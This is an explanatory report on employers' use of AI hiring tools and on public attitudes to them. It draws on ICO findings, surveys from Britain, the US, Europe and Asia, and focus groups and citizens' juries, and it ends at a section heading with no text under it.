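# Should employers use AI to hire? The trade-offs the public weighs

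## What do AI hiring tools do, and how widely are they used?

AI hiring tools filter, score, rank or interview job applicants, or recommend or decide whom to reject or hire. Some are simple, such as a web form that rejects anyone without the right to work in the country. Others score a CV against the employer's criteria, infer personality from a computer game, or grade the transcript of a video interview. Employers use them mainly because recruiters struggle to read all the applications they receive. *Early careers recruitment in 2025* (Isherwood, 2025) reports that 155 UK employers of graduates and school leavers handled over 1.8 million applications and made some 31,000 hires, or about 58 applications per hire.

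Defenders of AI hiring tools point to their speed and consistency, while critics fear hidden bias and unexplained rejections. Opinions depend heavily on what the software does and whether a person makes the final decision, and both vary a lot between employers.

### One application, step by step

A graduate applying to a large company's trainee scheme might first have to answer yes/no questions about whether she has the right to work in the UK and holds the required qualification. Recruiters call these "kill questions" because a wrong answer immediately ends the application. They appear in the *Key findings* chapter of *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report on employers' practice by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. At this stage, the software only enforces a rule that a person wrote, without evaluating her.

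Her CV then goes to a screening tool. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's guide for employers, *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), most such tools search the text for keywords that match the employer's criteria and turn the results into a score. CV-matching software instead extracts the main facts and measures how closely they resemble those in a CV that the employer treats as ideal. Either way, a good candidate can score badly if she describes her experience in unusual terms or has a gap in her employment.

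The next stage is a test or game, which may measure problem solving, working memory or personality traits. In the focus groups for Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), a study that the ICO commissioned, one graduate job seeker recalled clicking a mouse for about two minutes to pump up virtual balloons, trying to stop before each one burst. The participant doubted that this measured any skill. According to the department's guide, many psychometric tests lack scientific validity, with or without AI. However, some employers see a benefit in using them. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places, from people with little work history to compare. It gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements because it believes this is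 fairer to those without experience.

If the graduate gets through, she may record herself answering preset questions or type her answers to an AI chatbot. Software can score her written answers or a transcript of her spoken ones. Some tools also evaluate the language and tone of her speech to predict her personality type. Vendors have also offered systems that they claim can detect emotion or engagement in a candidate's face. The department's guide finds little or no scientific support for these systems, and the ICO saw no employer using emotion detection.

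The tool uses the results to calculate a "fit score", with weights that the recruiter has set. Hiring managers see the scores on a dashboard, usually in rank order, and invite people from the top of the list. The ICO found that employers mostly use these tools early, before any direct human contact, and in 2024 the department knew too little about tools for the final selection to describe them. Applicants therefore usually talk to a person before receiving an offer, but they may be rejected without doing so. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a typical application in which a score below the threshold may lead to rejection "before a human recruiter can review it".

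### Why "a human decides" can mislead

Revealing Reality sorted these arrangements into four levels of automation and put them to 33 people who had recently applied for jobs.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Light-touch | Filters applications on basic requirements | Judge everyone who passes the filter |
| Moderate | Narrows the pool, for instance by skills or keywords | Make the final hiring decision |
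| Comprehensive | Assesses candidates and makes recommendations | Oversee the process |
| Fully automated | Decides | Nothing |

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used a shorter, three-level scale in their experiment with American job seekers. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants so that a human could choose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. With screening, the manager never sees the applicants the software removed, while a manager who receives suggestions can still look at everyone.

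Scales like these describe how a process was designed, but they don't show which applications people actually read. In the earlier example, a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 places. Those two totals are the ICO's, and the figures that follow are illustrative. Yes/no questions remove 1,000 people. The other 9,000 take the assessment, where 5,000 fall below the pass mark and receive an automatic rejection email. The software ranks the remaining 4,000. Managers interview the top 400, hire 100 of them, and reject the 3,600 further down the list with a click, without opening their files. The company can truthfully say that people make its hiring decisions, because managers chose all 100 recruits, but nobody read the answers of 9,600 of the 9,900 applicants it rejected.

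The ICO considers nearly the same sequence in *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, a chapter of worked cases. It treats the pass-mark rejections as solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement. It treats the manager's bulk rejections the same way, regardless of the click. Rejections based on the yes/no questions are not solely automated decisions, because in the regulator's view applying a fixed rule involves no weighing up and so is not a "decision". Applicants who reached a face-to-face interview got a human decision. UK law attaches extra safeguards to solely automated decisions, so two applicants rejected in the same recruitment round can be in different legal positions.

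The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains that human involvement counts only if the person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring model months earlier does not qualify, nor does simply having access to the files. In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green and shows the manager their full answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

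The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025 and concluded that 16 were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, according to the report's *Introduction*. Most of the employers it spoke to had thought that their tools merely supported human decisions. The ICO did not audit these employers, and its figures can't show how common the practice is across the economy, because it looked for employers likely to use such tools, partly through case studies on vendors' websites, and they spoke to it voluntarily. The finding is better evidence that employers can be wrong about how much their software decides. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources (HR) and talent professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from Zinc, which sells background checks.

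Most of the job seekers in Revealing Reality's research assumed that no human took part in the early stages of an application, and most doubted that any employer ran the whole process without people. Both assumptions fit what the ICO saw. Participants were guessing from signs such as identical rejection emails or a suspiciously quick reply, and none could recall an employer telling them that it used automated decisions.

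### How many employers use them

The most widely cited American figures come from SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management. It surveyed 2,040 HR professionals in February 2025 for *2025 Talent Trends* and found that 43% of organisations were using AI for HR tasks, from training courses to payroll queries, up from 26% in 2024. The chapter *AI in HR* lists recruiting as the most common use, at 51%. That must be a share of the organisations using AI in HR, since only 43% of all organisations do, so about 22% of all organisations were recruiting with AI. Much of this use doesn't involve assessing applicants. Of the organisations recruiting with AI, 66% used it to write job descriptions and 44% used it to screen résumés. On these numbers, roughly one American organisation in ten was screening résumés with AI in early 2025.

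*The State of AI in HR 2026*, based on SHRM's next survey in December 2025, found that 39% of organisations used AI in their HR functions and 27% used it in recruiting, while 54% had none in HR and no plans to introduce it in 2026. The drop from 43% to 39% probably doesn't mean that HR use fell. The two surveys seem to have asked different questions (one about "HR tasks", the other about adoption by the HR function), SHRM weighted neither sample, and it gives the size of the later one as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. The figure for recruiting rose from about 22% to 27%.

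These percentages count organisations, but applicants care more about how many applications go through an AI tool. 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees had AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. The ICO also saw the tools mainly in vacancies that draw large numbers of applicants and in graduate or early-career schemes. A job seeker who sends fifty applications to big firms will therefore face automated screening much more often than the headline figure suggests.

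The meaning of "AI" also complicates estimates of use. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Among those with a recruitment management system, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applicants. This figure is higher than 27% partly because it excludes employers without such a system, and probably partly because people differ in what they call AI. An HR manager may not think of a keyword filter that has been in the recruitment software for years as AI, even though it rejects applicants too.

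British evidence is patchier. A 2024 survey by the CIPD, the professional body for HR, found that 31% of organisations used AI or machine learning in hiring, up from 16% in 2022, according to *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers*, on the trade site Onrec. The CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026) still describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited", with incremental growth in applicant tracking systems and online tests. Among graduate recruiters, 62% think they will use AI in recruitment within five years, according to the careers service Prospects Luminate. For the European Union, the figures on data.europa.eu, the official data portal, cover AI used for any purpose. The share of enterprises using it rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, so at most 20% could have been using it to hire in 2025.

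Applicants add to the pressure on employers. The CIPD found that 58% of employers had received more applications from unsuitable candidates over the past year, while 33% had received more from suitable ones. Of those recruiting, 27% complained of "excessive" use of generative AI in applications. Some job seekers in Revealing Reality's research said employers rarely answered them, so they pressed "Quick Apply" on most of the jobs they saw.

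### Whose opinion, and about what

Research on attitudes to these tools draws on different groups of people. Applicants say how they would want an employer to judge them. Members of the public who answer polls mostly give their views on a practice that employers apply to others. Members of a citizens' jury, a small and demographically mixed panel, hear witnesses for several days before they deliberate and vote. They therefore know far more than the average poll respondent and no longer represent that person's views.

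Applicants' views are worth separating from onlookers' because people react differently when a decision targets them than when they observe it, as Langer and Landers (2021), cited by Wang and colleagues, found. Wang and colleagues also note that the main choice experiment on human and algorithmic decision-makers, by Bansak and Paulson (2024), asked people to judge decisions about somebody else. An onlooker can think about the whole pool and may accept losing a few good candidates in return for a quick and orderly process, while an applicant has one application in that pool and may need a way to challenge the result. A mid-career participant in Revealing Reality's groups took the onlooker's view of junior vacancies, saying it hardly mattered if the software threw out some better people because "you'll still have 10 people who could do the job". The same participant thought automation too risky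 for senior or specialised roles.

Applicants' answers also call for caution. Many of the 33 had been rejected several times in the preceding months, and Revealing Reality warns that this may have affected their views. The 1,919 job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues chose the system they would rather face, but no real job depended on their choice.

Different groups of respondents raise much the same considerations. The first two are speed and cost. The software is cheaper than a recruiter and can process thousands of applications in less time, although the focus groups saw this mostly as a benefit to employers. Another is equal treatment, since a tool applies one standard to everybody, but that standard may carry old discrimination within it. Accuracy means whether the tool finds the people who can do the job, and one measure of it is the error rate, the share of qualified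 applicants whom the system wrongly rejects. An explanation tells the applicant what led to the decision. Human judgement means the ability to see past the criteria, as when a recruiter recognises a strong candidate who meets five out of six. Dignity, which researchers measure as respect or individual consideration, means being treated as a person with individual circumstances and not only as a data point.

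## How many people accept AI in hiring, and how do groups and countries differ?

Most people in Britain object to employers using AI even to screen job applicants. On 30 July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked whether it was acceptable or unacceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". According to The Global Recruiter's *Majority think AI job sift is ‘unacceptable’* (2026), 64% called it unacceptable and 26% acceptable, leaving about 10% who took neither side. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI to screen* reports a sample of 4,926 adults.

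The subject was in the news at the time. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had complained on a careers podcast about AI sifting CVs and about interviews over Zoom. YouGov also polled people on video interviews, and 70% said they would want to meet face to face if they had an interview tomorrow, while 16% would choose video. A video call doesn't need AI, so part of the objection to AI screening may come from a wider wish to deal with people in person.

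### What has moved since 2018

Eight years earlier, in April 2018, YouGov had surveyed 2,074 UK adults on the subject for the Royal Society of Arts, a charity. Sixty percent opposed using automated decision systems in recruitment and criminal justice. Only 14% knew that employers were using such systems to hire.

The rise from 60% to 64% is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but the two questions differ too much to show a trend. "Automated decision systems" suggests software that makes the decision, while "help narrow down" describes a milder use, so opinion may have hardened slightly if about as many people now object to the milder use. The safer reading is that about three in five Britons opposed such tools in 2018 and a similar share still do, even though millions of them have since started using AI themselves.

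Awareness of AI in hiring probably did change. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain in late 2022. Of those asked, 35% had heard of AI being used to assess people's eligibility for a job, and more than half were somewhat or very concerned about it. It was one of five uses, out of 17, for which concern outweighed perceived benefit. The others were driverless cars, autonomous weapons, targeted advertising for products, and targeted advertising for political parties.

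That survey also let people tick as many benefits and worries as they liked:

| Benefits of AI in recruitment | | Concerns about AI in recruitment | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster and easier | 49% | Professionals will rely on it too heavily | 64% |
| Less likely than humans to discriminate | 41% | Less able to take account of individual circumstances | 61% |
| Saves money | 32% | Harder to understand how decisions are reached | 52% |
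| More accurate than professionals | 13% | | |

People who see benefits in AI hiring tools mostly expect them to be fast or fair, and few expect them to pick better candidates than a recruiter would.

No later survey has asked the same question. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the second wave of the survey, asked 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight uses of AI, but not about employers using it to assess applicants. The most similar use it covered was assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, and concern about that rose from 44% to 59% in two years. General attitudes to AI have also become more negative, though less sharply. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

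### The fullest poll: Americans in December 2022

The most detailed poll on hiring comes from Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), which surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022. In that survey, 71% opposed AI making the final hiring decision, 7% were in favour and 22% were not sure. Opposition was lower for AI reviewing applications, with 41% opposed, 28% in favour and 30% not sure.

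Pew also asked respondents whether they would want to apply for a job with an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, and 66% said no while 32% said yes. Those who said no might still apply for such jobs in practice. Only 41% opposed AI reviewing applications, so at least a quarter of all respondents did not oppose this use but still would not want to apply. Some of them may have pictured AI making the final choice. Others may accept for applicants in general what they would rather not go through themselves.

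Respondents did not think AI worse than people across the board:

- 47% thought AI would do better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way, and 15% thought it would do worse.
- On identifying well-qualified applicants they split almost evenly, with 27% saying better, 23% worse and 26% about the same.
- On seeing potential in someone who doesn't perfectly fit the job description, 44% said worse and 17% better.
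- On working out who would get on with colleagues, 43% said worse and about 13% better.

Roughly a quarter were unsure about each of these.

Pew also asked people to give their main reason in their own words. Among those who would not want to apply, 44% mentioned the lack of a human side. A bartender in her 50s doubted that AI would see that she was sociable and a good team player. Another 10% thought the AI's design was likely to be flawed. One man in his 40s wrote that to AI "I'm not a person, just a series of keywords". Only 3% named bias or discrimination. Among those willing to apply, 28% cited fairness or objectivity, 14% said the AI made no difference to them, and 9% expected it to be thorough and accurate. Not all of them were enthusiastic. A woman in her 20s wrote, "It's not like I have much of a choice," and said she would apply because she needed a job.

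Among all US adults, about 29% gave the missing human side as their main reason, and about 9% gave the hope of fairer treatment. About 2% gave fear of biased software, although it dominates much of the expert debate. The other 98% might still care about evidence of bias, because the question asked for one main reason and people answered with whatever came to mind first.

In Pew's survey, 61% of respondents had heard nothing at all about employers using AI to hire, so many of the answers were first reactions.

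### Filter, help decide, decide

Pollsters have used different verbs for what the AI does, and the answers move with them.

| What the question asked about | Poll | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to narrow down applicants | YouGov, Britain, 2026 | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Reviewing applications | Pew Research Center, US, 2022 | 28% | 41% | 30% |
| Making the final hiring decision | Pew Research Center, US, 2022 | 7% | 71% | 22% |

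Pew asked the same people both questions in one survey, so the 30-point gap in opposition comes from what respondents thought the software would do, not from differences in country, year or sample.

The gap between the British and American figures for early screening is harder to interpret. Some of it arises because the share of people who were "not sure" was three times as high in Pew's American survey as in YouGov's British one. Among those who took a side, 59% of Americans opposed AI reviewing applications and 71% of Britons opposed AI narrowing them down, which reduces the gap from 23 points to 12. The polls were also taken three and a half years apart, and news about AI in that time may have changed opinions.

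Offering a middle answer changes the results more. In March 2024, YouGov asked 1,043 US citizens whether using AI "to evaluate job applications" was morally acceptable (*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). Of those asked, 11% said always, 41% sometimes and 35% never. So a majority accept AI in hiring at least sometimes, but only one in nine accept it without reservation. When YouGov asked the same question for *AI Technologies*, 9% said always, 34% sometimes and 32% never. Moral acceptability is also a low bar, because people can think a practice unwise or unpleasant without thinking it wrong.

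When a pollster offers only two answers, the large "sometimes" group has to choose one, and the British result suggests that many decide against AI in hiring. A 2026 survey of UK workers by ThriveMap, which sells hiring assessments, offered a different conditional answer. The Global Recruiter reported that 32% thought AI could support the decision so long as humans were involved, and a further 14% would be happy for AI to decide. In total, 46% accepted some role for AI, compared with 26% in YouGov's poll. ThriveMap has an interest in the higher figure, but the mention of human involvement probably explains much of the difference.

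Europe's largest poll on the subject shows how far a summary can drift from the question. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports interviews with 26,415 people in all 27 EU countries in April and May 2024. 62% viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively. The European Commission, which runs Eurobarometer, announced the results under the title *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Yet when interviewers went through particular uses of "digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence", support depended on the task:

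| Use at work | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% |
| Allocating tasks or managing shifts | 49% | 44% |
| Gathering additional information on job applicants | 43% | 50% |
| Selecting applicants for a job | 36% | 57% |
| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% |

Support varies a great deal from poll to poll, but in nearly all of them it falls as the software gets closer to deciding someone's livelihood. An older American survey of 2,000 adults by Yoh, a staffing firm, found much less opposition throughout but the same pattern. About 40% found AI unacceptable for selecting new hires, compared with about a fifth for screening résumés, according to HR Dive.

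### Which groups are more accepting

People with higher incomes or in higher occupational classes tend to be more accepting of AI in hiring. In YouGov's British poll, 30% of people in middle-class households (the ABC1 occupational grades) found AI screening acceptable, compared with 20% in working-class households (C2DE). Pew found a similar pattern in the United States, where 38% of people on higher incomes favoured AI reviewing applications, compared with 29% on middle incomes and 20% on lower incomes. In the EU, people who struggle to pay their bills most of the time were the least positive about nearly every use on the list.

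One explanation is that people with less money have more to lose from a wrong rejection. But the Ada Lovelace Institute found that people on lower incomes saw less net benefit in AI technologies generally, even after it controlled for other demographic differences. So at least part of the class gap probably reflects a broader expectation that new technology will benefit other people.

Differences by age and sex are smaller. In Pew's survey, 69% of people aged 50 and over would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring, compared with 63% of younger adults. Women over 50 were the most reluctant, at 73%, and men under 50 the least, at 58%. Eurobarometer found younger people more positive about every use it tested. Men were more positive than women about most uses. For example, 46% of men and 40% of women were positive about using AI to gather information about applicants.

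The ThriveMap survey did not fit this age pattern, as 44% of workers aged 18 to 24 wanted only humans to make recruitment decisions, nearly the same as the 45% among those aged 55 and over and more than in the age groups between. Young people may have encountered more of these tools, because employers use them most for the graduate and entry-level jobs that young people apply for. One vendor's survey can't establish that, but it is a reason not to assume that young people will get used to AI hiring.

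In the US, about 70% of White adults would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions, compared with 62% of Black, 61% of Hispanic and 54% of Asian adults. Distrust of human recruiters could explain some of this difference, because people who expect unfair treatment from a person may be less wary of AI. Among Black adults, 64% called racial bias in hiring a major problem, compared with only 30% of White adults.

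Other answers in the same survey complicate that account. Black and Hispanic adults were less likely than White adults to think AI would be better than humans at treating applicants the same way, but more likely to think it would be better at seeing a candidate's potential. Among Black adults who saw racial bias as a problem, 47% thought wider use of AI would ease it and 20% thought it would make it worse, compared with only about one in ten in the other groups who thought it would make it worse. Many Black Americans therefore seem to doubt both human recruiters and AI. Pew's group figures also don't adjust for age or income, which differ between ethnic groups and are themselves related to people's views.

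None of these polls separates people who have suffered discrimination in hiring from those who haven't, so ethnicity has to serve as a rough stand-in. The evidence on recent job seekers is nearly as poor. Half of the Americans who had applied for a job in the previous year had heard something about AI in hiring, against 39% of all adults. Working people were more opposed than those out of work to AI making the final decision, by 75% to 65%, but people out of work were also more often unsure. Yoh also found employed people slightly less accepting. In research covered by The Independent's *Four in five recruiters using AI to speed up hiring process* (2026), 63% of candidates felt that AI-led recruitment was less fair than human judgement, and 53% of job seekers believed that AI was rejecting them without human oversight. That is close to the proportion of Britons who reject AI screening in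 general polls, so there is no sign here that candidates are more relaxed about it than the general public.

### Countries, culture and familiarity

Eurobarometer is the only survey that has asked comparable samples in many countries the same question about using AI to select applicants. Malta was the only country where a majority (52%) viewed it positively, followed by Sweden and Cyprus at 45%. Positive views were least common in France (25%), Finland (29%), and Lithuania and Slovenia (both 31%).

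National culture does not easily explain such differences, since Sweden and Finland have a good deal in common but are 16 points apart. Finns object to this particular use of technology but are not wary of it at work in general. In Finland, 85% liked the idea of using it to improve safety, the highest share in the EU, and 64% liked it for allocating tasks. The French, by contrast, were among the most negative on nearly everything.

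Outside Europe and North America, evidence about attitudes to AI in hiring is patchy, and surveys about AI in general are more common. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of public opinion research, concludes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. It also notes that support varies widely with the task, so a country's general optimism is a weak guide to its views on recruitment.

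In a 2025 study of 48,340 people in 47 countries by KPMG and Melbourne Business School, close to 65% of Singaporean respondents saw AI as trustworthy, the highest share among the Asian countries surveyed, according to Human Resources Online's *New global study reveals high public adoption of AI across 47 countries*. But most job applicants in a survey that the National University of Singapore helped to conduct thought algorithmic decisions in recruitment were less fair than human-assisted ones, according to Md Nur's *AI-driven recruitment viewed as less fair by job applicants*.

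India is reputed to be the country most welcoming to AI in hiring. Asianet Newsable's *India leads in AI hiring confidence but experts warn of bias* covers a 2026 survey by ACCA, an international accountancy body, in which 52% of Indian respondents were confident in using an algorithm to support fair and unbiased recruitment, against 43% worldwide. The breakdown by generation suggests that age may explain the gap better than culture. Among Indian respondents, confidence was 54% in Generation Z, 48% in Generation Y and 27% in Generation X. An overall figure of 52% means that roughly two-thirds or more of the Indian sample belonged to Generation Z. If respondents elsewhere were older, age alone could produce the nine-point lead. An accountancy body's survey panel is also not representative of Indian job seekers.

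*AI recruitment India leads global hiring acceptance trends* (Kumar, 2026) reports research by the job site Indeed in 12 countries, in which only 8% of Indian candidates said they avoided AI tools. This figure should also be read with care, because candidates use AI tools themselves to find vacancies and write CVs, and those who do may still not want employers to use AI to assess their applications.

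Polls about AI in hiring are scarcer still in Africa and Latin America, where the available polls cover AI more generally. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt and some Gulf states used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, compared with 58% worldwide. Familiarity may therefore explain warmer attitudes, and individual answers in other countries partly support this. Among Americans who had heard a lot about AI in hiring, 43% favoured its use in reviewing applications, compared with 21% of those who had heard nothing. Europeans who knew how their employer used digital technology were more positive about every use.

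Familiarity is probably not the whole cause. People who like technology read more about it, so the liking may come first. Better-off people are both more aware and more favourable. Even among the Americans who had heard a lot, 52% would not want to apply. In Britain, awareness appears to have grown considerably since 2018 with no visible fall in opposition. In India, where AI use at work is very common, Stanford HAI recorded a 14-point rise in nervousness about AI between 2024 and 2025, the largest of any country surveyed.

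Trust in employers might matter as much, since applicants rely on the employer to set sensible criteria and review doubtful cases. The finding about Europeans who know what their employer does with technology fits that idea, because people may also trust an employer that explains itself. However, none of these polls measured trust in employers and acceptance of AI hiring together across countries. Distrust of human recruiters has some support as an explanation within the United States, but it is also untested as an explanation of differences between countries. For now, cultural explanations of those differences are guesses, and age, income and question wording can account for several of the gaps that people attribute to culture.

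### What people would trade

The same American may believe that AI would treat all applicants alike and that it would overlook an unusual candidate's potential. Pew's figures show how many people hold each belief, but not which matters more to them when an employer has to choose between a consistent tool and a perceptive but uneven recruiter. The British tick-lists have the same limit. They show that 64% worried about over-reliance and 49% welcomed speed, but not how much people cared about each item they ticked. Many people may have ticked a worry that matters little to them, and a few may care intensely about something hardly anyone else ticked.

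The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute told respondents that an accurate AI system can be hard to explain, and asked whether accuracy or explanation should come first in AI decisions generally. Of the respondents, 10% put accuracy first, and 26% wanted an explanation in some circumstances even if it made decisions less accurate. The most popular answer, at 31%, was that humans should always make the decisions and explain them. Those respondents rejected the trade-off, and a one-line survey question leaves no room to ask what they would accept if the human recruiter were slower, less consistent, or wrong more often.

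## What do people conclude when they discuss AI hiring at length?

People who spend hours or days discussing AI hiring mostly accept software that checks simple requirements. They become wary when it assesses candidates, and most refuse to let it decide alone. Polls show roughly the same order of preference, but discussions also reveal people's reasons and the conditions they would attach. The evidence is limited, since the two British discussions and one Irish discussion covered here involved about 70 people in total, not counting the 2019 juries that compared accuracy with explanation.

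### What job seekers said in 2025

The ICO published Revealing Reality's focus group research on 5 June 2025, alongside its strategy on AI and biometrics, according to *Job seekers crave transparency for ADM in recruitment* (Moss, 2025). Revealing Reality divided 33 job seekers into four groups of eight to ten. Three were for people applying for entry-level jobs, graduate schemes and mid-level professional posts. The fourth was weighted towards people who already disliked automated decision-making (ADM). Half the sample came from marginalised groups that biased software might harm most. Each focus group met online for about two hours.

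The moderators first asked participants about recent job applications, without mentioning automation. They then defined automated decision-making (ADM) broadly and went through the four levels, from light-touch filtering to full automation, so that participants had a similar understanding of each level before reacting to it.

Participants had no strong feelings about the broad definition, and at first none of them considered a process in which people and software worked together. Some who had experienced prejudice from managers expected software to be fairer. One imagined an interviewer whose "face drops" at a candidate's age or sex, and said that software was at least consistent. An entry-level job seeker thought software could learn from past hires and make future ones more equal. A mid-level participant disagreed, saying that systems trained on existing data "still tend to quite like young,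 white men".

Most participants assumed that people made better decisions. According to Revealing Reality, the only reasons they gave were that people have common sense and can read between the lines. They may be right, but few of them had thought much about how well recruiters choose.

**Light-touch filters** struck most participants as "business as usual", and many didn't count them as automation at all. Even one member of the group chosen for its hostility to automated decision-making found them fair enough if they only checked facts, such as whether an application arrived on time with the right documents. The graduates were a little more doubtful, because a filter might drop people who hadn't described their experience "using the right language". That objection applies more to keyword searches than to yes/no questions about qualifications. Participants were comfortable with filters where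 an answer was plainly right or wrong. The ICO draws a similar legal line between applying a fixed rule and making a decision.

**Moderate automation**, where software narrows the pool and a person makes the final choice, appealed to many as a compromise. One entry-level participant said that with both involved, "the cons of both sides are kind of in check". Most of the objections were again about keywords. Participants thought a keyword search would penalise people writing in a second language, people with unusual careers and people who were better at the job than at describing it. They thought it would also reward people who knew to include the right terms. One graduate described going through two pages of essential criteria for every application and working as many of the terms as possible into the CV and cover letter.

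**Comprehensive automation**, where software assesses candidates and makes recommendations under human oversight, drew mostly negative reactions. Participants worried about older applicants, people with learning disabilities, and people with accents or a need for adjustments that the software might not handle. But some of their anger was about the tests rather than the software that marked them. A graduate who didn't object to a computer scoring the answers said, "I see the game as the problem". One member of the negative-attitudes group thought this level was fairer than the previous, less automated one, because a test lets candidates demonstrate a skill while a keyword search only looks for the word.

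A mid-level participant also made the sharpest criticism of human oversight, calling it a waste of time to have AI assess people and then go back over its results "when you could have just looked in the first place". This is a difficulty for the compromise most of the others wanted. If a manager reviews every file properly, the employer saves little time. If the manager only skims the files the software marked down, as in the ICO's example of the red, amber and green candidates, the employer saves time but the rejected applicants get little human judgement.

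Full automation was the only level that all the participants disliked. They feared that software trained on past decisions would repeat old discrimination, and that it could not arrange adjustments that don't fit in a tick box. They also thought it would leave applicants no chance to show their personality and make an impersonal process worse.

Unanimity among 33 people is less striking than it sounds. If 7% of British job seekers were in favour, the same share as in Pew Research Center's poll of Americans, a random group of 33 would contain no supporters about one time in eleven. Revealing Reality deliberately recruited critics rather than choosing participants at random, and any supporters would have had to speak up in front of people who disliked the idea.

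### What they expected of employers

Almost all participants wanted employers to say when they used automated decision-making and how it worked, preferably before anyone applied. Some also wanted to know how much of the process a human oversaw. Almost all thought a person should make the final decision, with regular spot-checks along the way.

People wanted openness for different reasons. Graduates and mid-level professionals mostly treated it as a matter of principle. Entry-level job seekers hoped it would help them compete, and one looked forward to being able to "hack the system after a few attempts". A minority, often people less confident with technology, opposed full openness because they expected it to favour applicants who were good at gaming the software.

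Many also admitted that they probably wouldn't read the information if they had it. An agency recruiter, one of three people in the industry whom Revealing Reality interviewed, said that few candidates read the privacy policy on careers sites. Strong support for disclosure in a discussion is therefore weak evidence that many applicants would use it, though publishing the information can still help the few who want to challenge a rejection.

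Participants agreed that a fair system should consider only what affects performance in the job, but they counted fitting in with the team as part of that. Fit was also the quality they most trusted humans to judge, although it is one of the easiest for prejudice to influence. One graduate said that when panel members try to imagine working with someone, "all sorts of biases" come into it.

Recent rejections probably influenced all of these views. One participant put the response rate to direct applications at about 1%, and people in every group complained of vague rejection emails. Hardly anyone could be certain that software had judged them, so some of the apparent hostility to AI may have been hostility to employers who don't reply. Bad experiences also made software look better to participants who blamed prejudiced managers. Revealing Reality reports what "most" or "some" people thought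 without giving counts, so its findings are more useful for identifying people's reasons than for measuring how common each one is.

### A jury that met for four days

The Royal Society of Arts (RSA) gave its participants far more time. Its citizens' jury of 25 to 29 people from across England and Wales met over a weekend in May 2018 and for single days in June and October. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, funded the jury. The RSA chose jurors with a mix of positive, negative and neutral attitudes to technology, and paid £355 to those who attended every session. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019), the jurors heard 24 expert witnesses and had to answer one question: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The facilitators asked them to answer on behalf of society, not just themselves.

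Hiring was one of three case studies, along with healthcare and criminal justice. The witness was an employment lawyer specialising in discrimination, whose firm worked with both makers and users of AI tools. He explained that even the time of day can affect how a recruiter judges an application, whereas AI "doesn't get tired, sick or distracted". He also warned that an algorithm could reinforce unconscious bias and that an employer might be unable to explain how the algorithm had reached its conclusions. One of his examples was HireVue, a video interviewing platform that at the time compared candidates' tone and expressions with those of existing employees.

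The jurors were divided. Some liked the prospect of more consistent assessment. Others couldn't judge the tools without knowing how their makers had trained them, and asked whether software at a mostly white and male company would favour white men. Another juror asked who decides what a "top performer" is, which is easy to define in sales but hard in many other jobs. Several thought only a person could judge personality. The jurors distrusted the science behind video analysis, even though it lets candidates show some character at an early stage.

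The jurors were noticeably more positive about software that helped decide pay rises and promotions. They were comparing it with a line manager deciding alone, and one juror preferred the software because she believed her employer was discriminating against her over her age. Employees may also trust an assessment based on a record of their work more readily than one based on a CV and a short video. The lawyer pointed out that a system that identifies people to promote can also identify people to dismiss.

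In a later session, run with the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the jurors considered what employers should tell rejected applicants. They wanted specific feedback that would help the person do better next time. Since employers rarely give any at the early stages, jurors thought software might provide better feedback sooner. One juror contrasted hiring with medicine, where patients who are denied a treatment often can't change the reasons and need help accepting the decision.

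The jury ended with conditions for automated decisions in general:

- The data used to train a system should be unbiased and anonymised, and developers should collect no more than they need.
- Law and policy should set out who is responsible for testing and monitoring, and independent outsiders should audit the results.
- Organisations should tell people when they use such a system, and train the staff who work with it.
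- The law should require an explanation of particular decisions and provide a right of appeal.
- The system should make predictions for a person to consider, and leave the decision to that person.

On hiring, the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* highlights jurors' concern about explanation and their call for an external body to set and enforce guidelines for employers. Jurors did not want to leave this to employers because they thought an employer who bought a tool from another company would be even less likely to know how to manage it responsibly.

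### How witnesses and sponsors shape a verdict

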